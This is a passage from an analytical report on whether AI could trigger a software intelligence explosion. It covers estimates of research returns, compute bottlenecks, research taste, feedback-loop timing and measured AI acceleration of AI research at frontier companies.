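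The conclusion doesn't depend too heavily on $\lambda$. With $\lambda$ reduced to 1 and $r$ unchanged, the tenfold speed-up takes about 23 months instead of 17. With the earlier example of 0.7 and 0.5, which has almost the same $r$, it takes about 31 months. The uncertainty about $r$ matters much more. If $r$ were 0.73, the bottom of one of Ho and Whitfill's intervals, and $\lambda$ were 1, each doubling would take about 30% longer than the last.

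### Why the estimates could be wrong

There is little data behind these estimates. For every kind of software except chess, Erdil and colleagues had only one average growth rate, and nobody can check how well a curve fits a single point. They also report that often no measure of research effort makes the equation fit significantly better than assuming effort has no effect ($\lambda = 0$). Since research clearly does matter, the usual measures of it are evidently poor.

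Counting papers in one field can miss relevant research from another. Many language models use residual connections, which let information skip over layers of a neural network and were largely inspired by work in computer vision. A count of language-processing papers misses that work. Ho and Whitfill think that counting only the staff and computers of AI companies may make $r$ look too low, because academic research also contributes to progress and has probably grown more slowly. Including it would reduce the measured growth rate of effort and so increase the estimate of $r$. The central estimates are above 1 in most of the software fields, which favors the explosion hypothesis, but I would give this agreement limited weight because nearly all of those estimates depend on publication counts and would share their errors.

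A more serious objection is that computing power grew enormously during the years these estimates cover. Researchers could run more and larger experiments each year, so some of the progress attributed to their effort may have come from the hardware. Some discoveries also help only at large scale. The transformer, the neural-network design behind today's language models, brings relatively small gains unless developers train with a great deal of computation. If computing power stayed fixed, researchers would lose both advantages, and Chan and colleagues accept that $r$ would then be lower than the historical data suggest.

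It is hard to know how much lower. Forethought's best guess for $r$ is between 1 and 4 if hardware keeps growing, and between 0.5 and 2 if it doesn't. Ho and Whitfill find that their estimates would fall by a factor of three, all to below 1, if they treated computing power as a second input to research and made one standard assumption about how it combines with labour. The main reply is that better software also reduces the computing power each experiment needs, so a fixed stock of chips can run more experiments each year.

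The true value of $r$ could also be higher. The estimates for AI mostly measure training efficiency and leave out later gains from fine-tuning, better prompts and software that lets a model use tools. Forethought suggests that including these gains could raise $r$ by up to a factor of two, and that counting new abilities as well as greater efficiency might double it again. These adjustments account for much of the gap between the estimate of 1.4 for computer vision and the top of Forethought's range, but they are informed guesses and nobody has measured them.

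### Running out of ideas

Even if $r$ is above 1 today, it can't stay there forever, because there must be some limit to what a given set of chips can do. At that limit $r$ would be zero, since no amount of research would improve the software further. If the limit is close, acceleration might end almost as soon as it begins.

Forethought's *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (2025) models this by having the returns to research fall as software approaches its limits. It assumes those limits are 6 to 16 orders of magnitude of efficiency away, so the best possible software would do between a million and 10 quadrillion times as much with the same hardware.

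How long progress accelerates depends heavily on where in this range the limit lies. Suppose $r$ starts at 1.4 and falls by the same amount with every doubling until it reaches zero at the limit. If the limit is 6 orders of magnitude away, there are about 20 doublings left, and $r$ drops below 1 after fewer than six of them. Progress would accelerate until software was about fifty times as efficient as at the start, then slow down. If the limit is 16 orders of magnitude away, progress would accelerate for about 15 doublings, making software more than thirty thousand times as efficient. The tenfold speed-up that Chan and colleagues calculated takes at least 8.5 doublings, so on this assumption it would be ruled out if the limit were 6 orders of magnitude away but might be possible if it were 16.

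Forethought sees no good reason for the limit to be just above the level of the first systems that can automate AI research. Humans were the first species on Earth intelligent enough to do science, and more intelligent ones are possible. The first such systems will also probably need orders of magnitude more computation to train than a human brain performs while growing up, which suggests that much more efficient ways of learning exist. This argument makes a nearby limit unlikely, but it doesn't show how fast returns will fall before AI reaches a distant one. AI researchers could run out of ideas they can find long before they reach what is physically possible.

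### What a fitted curve can and can't show

When $r$ is above 1, the equation leads to infinite efficiency at a finite date. Ord doubts that anyone working on these models believes this will happen. An exponential curve can describe a population's early growth well, even though the population will eventually run short of food or space. Jones's equation could likewise describe AI progress over a wide range before it stops working, which would be enough for an intelligence explosion.

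The equation may not work over the range that an explosion would cover. Economists developed and tested it on economies whose technology and research effort grew by a few percent a year. The necessary increase in software efficiency isn't unusually large. Chan and colleagues' calculation involves 8.5 doublings, or about a 360-fold improvement, while efficiency in training language models doubled about sixteen times between 2012 and 2023, going by the eight-month doubling time that Forethought cites. But the number of researchers might jump from thousands to millions at the moment of full automation and then rise another 360-fold, and no field has experienced anything similar. The equation has no limit on how many researchers can usefully work at once, so it implies that enough of them could make any amount of progress in five minutes. Trammell's alternative, in which the tools available at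 the time limit how much parallel work is useful, avoids this problem but is harder to estimate, as Ho and Whitfill point out.

Different equations can also fit the same history and then diverge. Ord suggests one in which the growth rate is proportional to the logarithm of $A$. This could happen if $A$ were the number of AI researchers and each became slightly more productive as the group grew, because they learned from one another. Growth would accelerate forever but never become infinite. As $A$ rises from 20 to 400, the growth rate doubles in Ord's equation and rises by a factor of 1.8 in Jones's equation with $\lambda - \beta = 0.2$, a difference that would be hard to detect in noisy data. But as $A$ rises from 400 to 400 million, the growth rate rises 3.3-fold in Ord's equation and 16-fold in Jones's. In both equations, each improvement also speeds up research immediately, whereas developers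 often have to train a new system before they can use what they have learned.

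## How experiments and training time limit the speed-up

The growth equation counts only researchers. But to find out whether a new training method is better, a researcher usually has to train one model with it and another without it, and both take chips. In a software-only explosion, the number of automated researchers would grow while the stock of chips for their experiments stayed the same. Tadepalli does not include shortages of computing power for experiments and training in the model in which 49% of runs ended in an explosion.

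### Whether labour can replace experiments

A taxi firm with ten cars gains nothing by hiring an eleventh driver for the same shift, but a farm can control weeds with either workers or herbicide. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace another. It is the percentage change in the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1%. If wages double relative to the price of herbicide and the farm responds by using four times as much herbicide per worker, σ is 2. If it uses twice as much, σ is 1. The taxi firm keeps one driver per car regardless of what drivers and cars cost, so its σ is 0. Economists call inputs substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1.

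For AI research the inputs are computing power for experiments, $K$, and labour, $L$. A standard formula combines them into research effort:

$$F = \left(\gamma K^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} + (1-\gamma)L^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

Here $\gamma$ is the weight on computing power. The table shows the factor by which research effort rises as labour grows, with $K$ fixed and the inputs weighted equally.

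| σ | 100 times the labour | 1,000,000 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30 | 250,000 | no limit |
| 1 | 10 | 1,000 | no limit |
| 0.83 | 6 | 24 | 32 |
| 0.5 | 1.98 | 2.00 | 2 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

When σ is below 1, there is a limit to how much extra labour can speed up progress, and that limit depends heavily on the value of σ. Davidson's post *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* finds that, in a case equivalent to a σ of 0.83, an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would speed up software progress about thirtyfold. Even with that limit, years of progress would fit into months. With a σ of 0.5, the same supply of researchers would only double the pace.

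In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) work out when progress would accelerate without limit on fixed hardware. If σ is above 1, the familiar condition applies and $r$ must exceed 1. If σ is exactly 1, $r$ must exceed $1/(1-\gamma)$. With two-thirds of the weight on computing power, this threshold is 3, which is why Ho and Whitfill's estimates fell short once divided by three. If σ is below 1, even a large $r$ isn't enough, and ideas would have to get easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu consider this implausible because a fixed group of human researchers could then cause an explosion by themselves.

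### Two estimates that disagree

To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu looked at how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek divided their resources between 2014 and 2024. They had 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Staff numbers came from a business database, wages from financial statements and job postings, and the price of computing from the rental rates of the chips each company probably used. They then fitted

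$$\ln\frac{K}{H} = \text{constant} + \sigma\ln\frac{w}{p}$$

where $H$ is the number of staff, $w$ the wage and $p$ the price of computing. The estimate of σ was 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. When researchers became twice as expensive relative to computing, companies used about six times as much computing per researcher. On this evidence the two are strong substitutes.

The result reverses if experiments have to grow with the largest models. An idea that helps a small model may do nothing for a large one, so a company might need to test ideas near the scale of its frontier training runs. Whitfill and Wu's alternative version replaces raw computing power with the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run, which is proportional to research computing divided by training computing. This version gave a σ of −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative σ is impossible in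 the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would put AI companies in the position of the taxi firm.

The same purchases can support both conclusions because the price of computing and the price of a frontier experiment moved in opposite directions. If computing becomes ten times cheaper but frontier training runs use a hundred times as much of it, each frontier-scale experiment costs ten times as much. A company that spends a growing share of its budget on computing then appears to be buying more of something that got cheaper, if we measure raw computing. If we count experiments instead, the company is spending more on something that got more expensive, as buyers do when they can't manage without it.

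Neither estimate is strong enough to settle the matter. Whitfill and Wu had no direct data on research computing, so they took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on it as on training in 2024 and applied that ratio to every company in every year. This assumption fixes the number of frontier experiments, and they warn that the frontier estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio has changed. It also puts training computing on both sides of the fitted equation, which probably explains much of the close fit (the equation accounts for 98% of the variation). The raw-computing estimate is also sensitive to how computing prices are calculated. It fell from above 1 to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu used a different method, though they describe that result as qualitatively similar.

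The speed-up depends most on whether small experiments can replace large ones. If researchers can reliably predict the result of a full-scale run from one a thousandth of the size, they can run a thousand experiments with the compute needed for one full-scale run. In Whitfill and Wu's model, a constant advantage of this kind doesn't affect whether progress explodes. But AI researchers who kept getting better at extrapolating from small runs would get a growing number of useful experiments from the same chips. Chan and colleagues report that some extrapolations from very small scales already work, though small experiments may be a poor guide to what works at ever larger scales.

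More efficient software would relieve the shortage if each doubling of efficiency let the same chips run twice as many experiments as well as twice as many AI researchers. Research effort would then double whatever the value of σ, and progress would again accelerate when $r$ is above 1. This would not work if experiments have to stay near the scale of frontier training runs, because better algorithms let a developer get more out of a run that size but don't reduce the number of chips it takes. Developers could also move to research that needs a lot of thought and little computing, which today's companies may have neglected because human researchers are expensive.

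In *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments*, Ho and Whitfill propose testing some of this directly by giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and measuring how much each group improves the software. They would also check whether algorithms that work in small training runs keep working in large ones. They don't expect the results to settle the debate, partly because a test at frontier scale requires a frontier company's hardware. A year later the evidence had not changed much. Chan and colleagues still relied on Whitfill and Wu's data and called for more, and *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) cites the same 2025 work when it lists experimental computing as a possible bottleneck.

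### How research taste saves experiments

Whitfill and Wu treat all research labour as equally good, but a researcher who chooses experiments well gets more from the same chips. *You can't skip exploration*, an essay on the LessWrong forum, divides research output into how many experiments people run, how much general insight they draw from each, and how well they choose what to try. Research taste covers the last two.

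Suppose one idea in twenty works. A researcher who tests ideas at random needs an average of twenty runs for each success. A colleague with better taste approves 80% of the ideas that would work and only 20% of those that wouldn't. Out of every 100 ideas, she tests 4 good ones and 19 bad ones, so she needs fewer than six runs for each success. Her better taste therefore increases her successes as much as having about 3.5 times as many chips would. She needs 25 ideas for each success instead of 20, but a company with millions of automated researchers would have plenty of ideas.

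Even a perfect judge needs one run to confirm each success, so perfect taste in this example helps at most as much as having twenty times as many chips. To gain more, the judge would have to think of better ideas as well as reject bad ones, or find smaller experiments to answer the same question.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, makes research taste central to its model of how AI might improve itself. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) argues that automating coding would matter less and less as computing for experiments ran short, and that the fastest accelerations would then come from better taste. The model assigns the median researcher a taste of 1 and a researcher at the 99.9th percentile a taste of 3.7, which means that the latter makes 3.7 times as much research progress from the same experiments.

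These figures give a rough estimate of how much expert-level AI could raise research productivity without surpassing the best people. If taste follows the model's distribution, which is bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale, the average researcher's taste is about 1.1. Giving every experiment to a copy of a researcher at the 99.9th percentile would make research about 3.4 times as productive. This gain would happen only once, and it would probably be smaller in practice because companies already let their best researchers make many of the most expensive choices.

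Superhuman taste could add much more if the scale continues beyond the human range. The AI Futures Project defines a "superintelligent AI researcher" as one whose lead over the company's best human researcher is twice that researcher's lead over the median. If each step of the same size multiplies taste by 3.7, such a system's taste would be about $3.7^3$, or 51, times the median researcher's. The model's limits on taste would reduce this somewhat. The evidence for the scale is a survey with 12 responses, and it covers only differences among people. Nobody has observed what a researcher three times as far above the median as the best human would achieve.

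If taste improves fast enough, progress can accelerate despite a shortage of experiments. Let $m$ be the number of times taste doubles when software efficiency doubles on fixed hardware. Each doubling of efficiency then multiplies the value of every experiment by $2^m$, while the effort needed for steady progress rises by a factor of $2^\beta$, as in the growth equation. If $m$ is larger than $\beta$, progress accelerates with no extra chips or labour. The AI Futures Project calls this a taste-only singularity. With $\beta = 0.5$, taste would have to improve by more than 41% each time efficiency doubled.

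Eli Lifland, one of the model's developers, chose parameters that give a taste-only singularity a 38% chance. In his simulations, the chance of going from fully automated coding to superintelligence is 26% within a year and 43% within three years. He raised these to 30% and 60% after considering factors the model leaves out, such as automated hardware research. The project acknowledges that many of the model's inputs are intuitive guesses, so these estimates are informed opinions, though the calculations behind them are explicit.

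### Can AI systems predict which ideas will work?

Researchers have begun to test AI systems' research taste directly. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) describes a test in which a model reads two research ideas and predicts which will do better on a set of benchmarks. For comparison, 25 human experts made the same kind of prediction on 45 pairs of ideas about language processing, working in groups of five and spending more than 45 minutes in total on each pair. Off-the-shelf models such as OpenAI's o3 did no better than random guessing, even when they could look up related papers.

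Those models date from early 2025, and specialized training may matter as much as general ability. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) describes fine-tuning small models, with 8 billion weights, on pairs of competing ideas and their scores from public leaderboards. The models learn to predict which idea will win before anyone runs an experiment. According to Chan and colleagues, AI systems now predict which research ideas will succeed more accurately than human experts in some situations.

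The newest models still do poorly on tests of expert judgement. Baig, Joren and Benton built the TASTE benchmark from 92 comparisons between AI safety research proposals. They estimate that experienced researchers would agree with their peers' preference 77% of the time. Frontier models scored from about 41%, no better than chance, to 60% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. With only 92 comparisons, a score of 60% has a standard error of about five percentage points, so Fable 5 is probably better than chance and clearly worse than the experts.

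The experts disagreed a good deal. Anthropic reports an estimated agreement of 53% before they discussed the proposals, and 68% after discussion and after dropping the preferences they did not hold strongly. TASTE also can't reveal superhuman taste, because it scores models against human preferences. A model that correctly rejected a popular but useless proposal would lose marks. Only experimental results can show that a model chooses better than people do.

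*TasteVal* (2026) compares AI systems with human experts at choosing experiments and expresses the systems' skill, or taste, as a multiplier on computing power. It estimates how quickly taste improves by plotting this multiplier against each system's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general measure of AI ability. The AI Futures Project's forecasts are very sensitive to this rate of improvement. *TasteVal* also applies its estimate to a second forecasting model, in which more capable AI speeds up research only by making automated labour more productive. That effect alone was too weak to cause an intelligence explosion. Better taste adds to the feedback by making experiments more productive too, but the full effect requires a laboratory where AI directs every experiment.

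### The time one loop takes

Research takes time, even with perfect taste and plenty of chips. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, it takes a long time to learn whether a change to an algorithm improved a model. A company that wants to use the improvement in research may then have to train a new system. Ord calls the time for one full turn of the feedback loop the "generation time" and argues that models of an intelligence explosion have neglected it.

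Jones's equation leaves out generation time, which is how long each pass through the feedback loop takes. This matters little when the loop is short. With a microphone 30 metres from its loudspeaker, for example, feedback raises the volume in steps of about a tenth of a second, and a smooth curve describes it well enough. But the steps in AI research can last months, which makes it much harder for a mathematical model to produce infinite growth by a finite date.

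Let $T_n$ be the length of the $n$th loop. The time for infinitely many loops is

$$t_\infty = T_1 + T_2 + T_3 + \dots$$

Ord proves that ability becomes infinite by a finite date only if this sum is finite and ability grows without bound from loop to loop. If the sum is infinite, only a finite number of loops can finish before any given date. Each loop adds a finite amount of ability, so ability is still finite on that date.

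The loops have to shrink fast enough for their total length to be finite, for instance by half each time. If they last 1 year, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the total has no limit, though it takes more than 12,000 loops to pass ten years. The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described a case in 1985 where each loop takes half as long as the last. Suppose AI researchers take two years to double the speed of computers. They then run twice as fast themselves, so the next doubling takes one year and the one after that six months. After four years their speed would be infinite.

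The size of each improvement matters little to whether growth becomes infinite. Ord compares two extreme cases. In the first, the time taken by the $n$th loop shrinks as $1/n$, and each loop multiplies ability $A$ by $2^A$. Ability grows extremely fast but never becomes infinite. In the second, loop times shrink slightly faster, as $1/n^{1.01}$, and the $n$th loop adds only $1/n$ to ability, yet ability becomes infinite at a finite date.

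Shrinking doubling times can therefore be misleading. If a company releases one new system a year, and three successive systems are 2, 4 and 16 times as good as the one before, the doubling time falls from twelve months to six and then three. Growth is faster than exponential, but every loop still takes a year. Ord thinks this kind of growth, which never becomes infinite, is more likely than the growth towards infinity in Jones's equation.

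### What happens when loops can't get any shorter

A minimum loop time would slow progress long before ability approached infinity. Suppose each loop doubles ability, the first takes six months, and each is 10% shorter than the last. The first 17 loops take 50 months in total, and the eighteenth takes one month. Without a minimum, the eighteenth and infinitely many later loops would fit into the next ten months. If no loop can take less than a month, only ten would fit in that time, and ability would keep doubling once a month.

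Ord expects an explosion to go roughly as follows. Progress is exponential at first, at the speed of human research. As AI takes over more of the work, loops get shorter and the growth rate climbs. Once the loops reach their minimum length, growth settles into a much faster exponential if each loop still improves ability by the same proportion, or becomes linear if each loop adds only a fixed amount. Finally, progress levels off as ability approaches some limit.

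A minimum loop time doesn't rule out an intelligence explosion as this report defines it. If ability doubled every month, it would grow about 4,000-fold in a year, compared with fourfold at the original six-month pace. Ord points out that a constant tenfold speed-up would bring a decade of progress every year, with many of the same dangers.

The minimum could still matter a lot if it is close to today's loop times. Chan and colleagues report that training runs can take three months or more. In their calculation of a tenfold speed-up, the ninth doubling of software efficiency takes about two weeks. To keep up that pace, a company that trained a new system every three months would have to get about six doublings from each system, or use improvements without waiting for a complete training run.

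Post-training is one way to do that. A developer can repeatedly improve an existing model through fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or better tools, and put each new version to work on research. Ord doubts that the fastest loops can produce large gains by themselves. An agent can redesign its own scaffold (the software that gives it tools and organises its work) in seconds, but he expects the gains to run out soon if the underlying model stays the same.

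More efficient training would also shorten the loop. Genewein and colleagues cite estimates that the computation needed to reach a given ability falls by a factor of three to six each year. At those rates, reproducing a system that took 90 days to train would take 15 to 30 days a year later. Developers have generally used such savings to train better systems instead, but they could divide the gains between speed and ability. If software became 360 times as efficient, as in Chan and colleagues' calculation, the same chips could deliver the equivalent of 19 times as much training as the original 90-day run in under five days.

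Chan and colleagues say that it is unclear how far either approach can go, and that there is no direct evidence on how much slow processes would limit an explosion. Ord suggests requiring frontier companies to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Outsiders could then see whether the loop was getting shorter or had stopped getting shorter.

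## What has been measured of AI's contribution to AI research

AI systems already do some of the research that improves AI, and companies and outside researchers have begun to measure how much. Some figures give the share of the work that AI does, others give how much faster researchers work with its help, and a few give how much faster AI itself is improving. These figures can be very different, as a hypothetical example shows.

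Suppose a researcher takes twelve weeks to test a new training method. She spends five weeks writing code, one week deciding what to try and interpreting the results, and six weeks waiting for models to train. Then an AI system takes over the coding and finishes it almost instantly. It now does 83% of her former work, and her labour is six times as productive because she spends one week on each project instead of six. But the models train no faster, so the project still takes seven weeks, and research on training methods goes only 1.7 times as fast. If this kind of research accounts for half of AI progress, and the other half comes from adding chips at the same rate as before, AI progress speeds up by a factor of less than 1.4.

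A researcher could run more projects at the same time, but only with more chips. An AI system's share of the work can also understate its effect on progress. A system that contributed only one excellent idea would have done a tiny share of the work but might have a large effect on progress.

### The share of the work that AI does

Chan and colleagues report that AI's share of approved code at Anthropic rose from low single digits in January 2025 to more than 80% in May 2026. This share is a poor measure of AI's contribution to research, because a routine test can contain as many lines of code as the change that makes a new training method work.

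Anthropic's R&D Automation Index estimates how much of the company's AI research and development, including work other than coding, its model Claude completes with only high-level human supervision. The estimate rose from about 1% in early 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, so the index partly depends on their judgement. It also can't be converted directly into a research speedup. If the work Claude now leads used to take 26% of research time and now took none, research would be 1.35 times as fast, not counting Claude's help with the other 74%.

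The company also gives its models a piece of training code and measures how much faster they can make it run. The speed-up has grown from about 3x to about 52x. This is evidence of skill at an important task, but a frontier developer has already tuned its own code, so it has much less left to gain. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by the economist Tom Cunningham and colleagues, gives the example of code that already gets half of the possible performance out of a chip, so no programmer could make it more than twice as fast.

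OpenAI announced in September 2026, in a post titled *Research acceleration*, that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". OpenAI uses the term for a system that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people still set the priorities. According to Help Net Security, people had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully. Whether such a task counts as done by AI therefore depends on how much human help is allowed. Chan and colleagues add that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks, which experienced researchers can complete in hours or days.

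### Tests of complete research projects

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, July 2026) tested whether agents could carry out a study from beginning to end. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 were given research questions from unpublished work, so they could not have read the answers. The agents did all of the engineering, but the researchers behind the unpublished work rejected both of the resulting studies. A further run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions gave similar results. Two cases can't establish a failure rate, and researchers may judge harshly when someone else answers their question. Still, the results fit Ord's view that programming is the easier part.

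Other results are more favorable to the agents. Chan and colleagues cite AI systems that worked autonomously on an AI safety research problem and found better solutions than human experts. They also cite an automated pipeline that generated research ideas, ran the experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a leading machine-learning conference. Workshops usually have lower standards than the main conference, and a single accepted paper doesn't show how many poor ones the pipeline would produce.

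Benchmarks allow many more tests, but they need a score, which narrows the task. In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert makes this criticism of PostTrainBench, which tests agents on post-training. He argues that more than 90% of the difficulty in doing post-training well lies in the last 1–3% of performance, especially in getting it without making the model worse at other things. An agent can therefore raise one score quickly and still be far from able to post-train a leading general model. The 90% figure is an experienced practitioner's impression, but the distinction matters because a company that releases a model has to balance hundreds of abilities, and improving one often harms another.

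### How much faster researchers work

The most careful experiments on individual speed have found surprisingly small effects. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reports two rounds of trials with open-source software developers. In early 2025, using AI made tasks take 19% longer, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. In a later round, returning developers finished their tasks in 18% less time with AI, and new recruits in 4% less, but the confidence intervals for both estimates include zero.

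METR thinks that AI from late 2025 probably sped the developers up, and that the true effect may be much larger than the trials showed. Some developers and tasks dropped out of the experiment, presumably because people who gain the most from AI are the least willing to work without it. The trials also measured ordinary software development with older models, so we can't use them to estimate how much AI helped researchers at a frontier company in late 2026.

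Staff at those companies give much higher figures. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees who used its most capable internal model said AI made them about 12 times as productive on average in October 2026. This was double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

METR gives these polls very little weight because people answered them with little effort and METR's earlier trials had shown that developers' estimates of their own speed-up can be unreliable. METR (2026) had already criticised a staff survey for its small sample, coarse questions and framing in a May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report. Even an accurate answer of 12 wouldn't mean that the company was making progress 12 times as fast. For example, the researcher described at the start of this section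 could honestly have answered six.

Ord points out that a researcher who delegates a four-hour task to AI doesn't gain the understanding she would have got from doing it herself, a loss that none of these figures include. He also expects at least one blatant error in every hour of conversation with today's best models, and further mistakes that only a specialist would notice. If he is right, slower thinking or hidden faults will later take back part of the time saved today, and a poll about this week's productivity wouldn't measure this.

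### How much faster Anthropic's models are improving

The best direct evidence on the speed of AI progress comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR spent eleven weeks, from August to October, interviewing staff and examining internal data, including training records, computing figures and scores for unreleased models. Its main conclusion is that Anthropic was improving its models' capabilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considers this estimate very uncertain and that the true speedup could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

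The estimate relies on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks. METR found that the index rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

A faster rise in AI capability scores doesn't show that AI caused the acceleration. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several kinds of curve to four measures of AI capability and checked which best predicted data it had held back. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, which Epoch AI attributed to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Human researchers could have produced that kind of acceleration without AI's help.

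METR therefore tried to separate the causes of the acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training computation was not one of them, and guessed that the use of AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. Applied to the 1.9-fold figure, that estimate means AI raised the pace from 1 to about 1.7, and other causes added the remaining 0.2. Anthropic's researchers mostly used AI as an assistant. Responding to the report, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said METR had concluded that AI couldn't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own. This suggests that systems still short of expert level can already speed up progress noticeably.

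There are good reasons to be cautious about the 1.7 figure. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate how much the models have improved at other tasks. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the following year look fast by comparison. Outsiders can't check the 80% figure because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. McCandlish defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster.

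Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, a post by a writer who works at OpenAI, describes another objection from some sceptics, who noticed that Anthropic's spending on computing was growing even faster than its models' capabilities. METR's finding doesn't fully answer them, because it rules out faster growth only in the computation used for training. A company also uses chips to run experiments and research agents. If Anthropic greatly expanded both, some of the apparent effect of better AI might come from having many more chips.

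Anthropic's estimates have been moving in the same direction as METR's. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, Anthropic put the speed-up at 1.5 or more in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September 2026. Anthropic did not find a sustained doubling that it could attribute to AI. Its estimate in the card for a later model, Haiku 5.5, was 1.7. METR got a higher figure because it included newer models that Anthropic had not released. All three estimates come from much the same data, so they do not independently confirm one another.

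Anthropic has nevertheless begun to treat the change as serious. Shortly before METR published its report, the company told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" its own policy's definition of dramatic AI-driven acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models of mid-July had crossed the company's early-warning threshold, but agreed with the company that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. METR also thought Anthropic's public risk report in August had understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

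METR saw no evidence of a major bottleneck in algorithms, computing or data that would stop progress over the following twelve months. But it changed its mind about possible bottlenecks several times during the assessment and said it wasn't confident. The assessment covers only one company. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that, for publicly released models, the abilities relevant to AI R&D are also becoming harder to measure.

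### How strong the feedback loop is

A company can double its pace once and then stay at the new pace. Cunningham and colleagues estimate how close the loop is to making progress accelerate by itself, and write its strength as a product of three numbers:

$$G = r \times \varepsilon_{R,C} \times \varepsilon_{C,A}$$

Here $r$ is the returns to research effort, $\varepsilon_{R,C}$ is how much research effort rises when AI capabilities improve, and $\varepsilon_{C,A}$ is how much capabilities improve when software becomes more efficient. If $G$ is above 1, progress accelerates without any growth in human labour or training computation. With full automation, $\varepsilon_{R,C}$ and $\varepsilon_{C,A}$ multiply to 1, so the condition is again $r > 1$. While people still do part of the research, a gain in software efficiency may increase research effort much less.

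Cunningham and colleagues measure capabilities in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. With their values for the other quantities, each extra point would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive for progress to sustain its own acceleration. Using engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, they estimate that the actual gain has been about 9% per point since the launch of coding agents. That is roughly 60% of the required gain, so $G$ is about 0.6.

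A loop with $G$ below 1 can still make a large difference. Suppose that hiring and new chips raise software efficiency by 1%. The better AI then adds another $G$%, that gain adds $G^2$%, and so on. The total is

$$1 + G + G^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-G}$$

If $G$ stays constant and human and computing inputs keep growing steadily, software efficiency eventually grows at this multiple of its rate without the loop.

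| Strength of the loop, $G$ | Eventual growth rate compared with no loop |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 times |
| 0.2 | 1.25 times |
| 0.4 | 1.7 times |
| 0.6 | 2.5 times |
| 0.9 | 10 times |
| 1 or more | keeps rising |

So a loop too weak to cause an explosion can still speed up progress, and a twofold speed-up doesn't mean that an explosion has begun. The table also shows why small errors in $G$ matter more as it approaches 1. Raising $G$ from 0.1 to 0.2 hardly changes the growth rate, while raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 doubles the rate.

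Cunningham and colleagues call the estimate of 0.6 a back-of-the-envelope calculation. Its weakest input is probably the 9%, which relies on the kind of self-report that METR distrusts. If engineers overstate how much AI helps them, the true figure is below 0.6. But the 9% also averages over a period when AI was becoming more useful, so it may understate what the newest models add. Cunningham and colleagues see ample evidence that the gain per point has been rising lately, and they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

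The 15% threshold is also uncertain. All else equal, it would fall to 9% if $r$ were about two-thirds higher. Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of $r$ for language models varied by more than that, from 0.96 to 1.9, depending on how they measured research effort.

Estimates of how fast software efficiency improves also vary, from threefold a year for pretraining alone to tenfold for the whole process of building a model. Faster improvement implies a higher $r$ and so a lower threshold. Part of this effect cancels out, because if efficiency has grown faster than we thought, each gain must have added less to capabilities. There is also no public data on how much computing power companies use to run AI for their own research. The difference between 9% and 15% is smaller than these uncertainties, so we can't use the calculation to say with confidence which side of the threshold AI research is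 on.

Ramez Naam, a futurist and science fiction writer, thinks the loop is much weaker. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, he estimates that it would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. If he measures strength on the same scale as Cunningham and colleagues, $G$ is between 0.1 and 0.2, compared with their 0.6. According to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, his main reasons are that AI automates only short pieces of research in OpenAI's data, that each further gain takes exponentially more computing and money, and that he saw no sign of AI progress speeding up.

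METR published evidence against that last point two months after Naam wrote. According to Mowshowitz, someone looking only at public models can still argue that the pace hasn't changed, apart from one jump with Claude Mythos. The acceleration becomes clear when the unreleased models are included, but Naam didn't have their scores.

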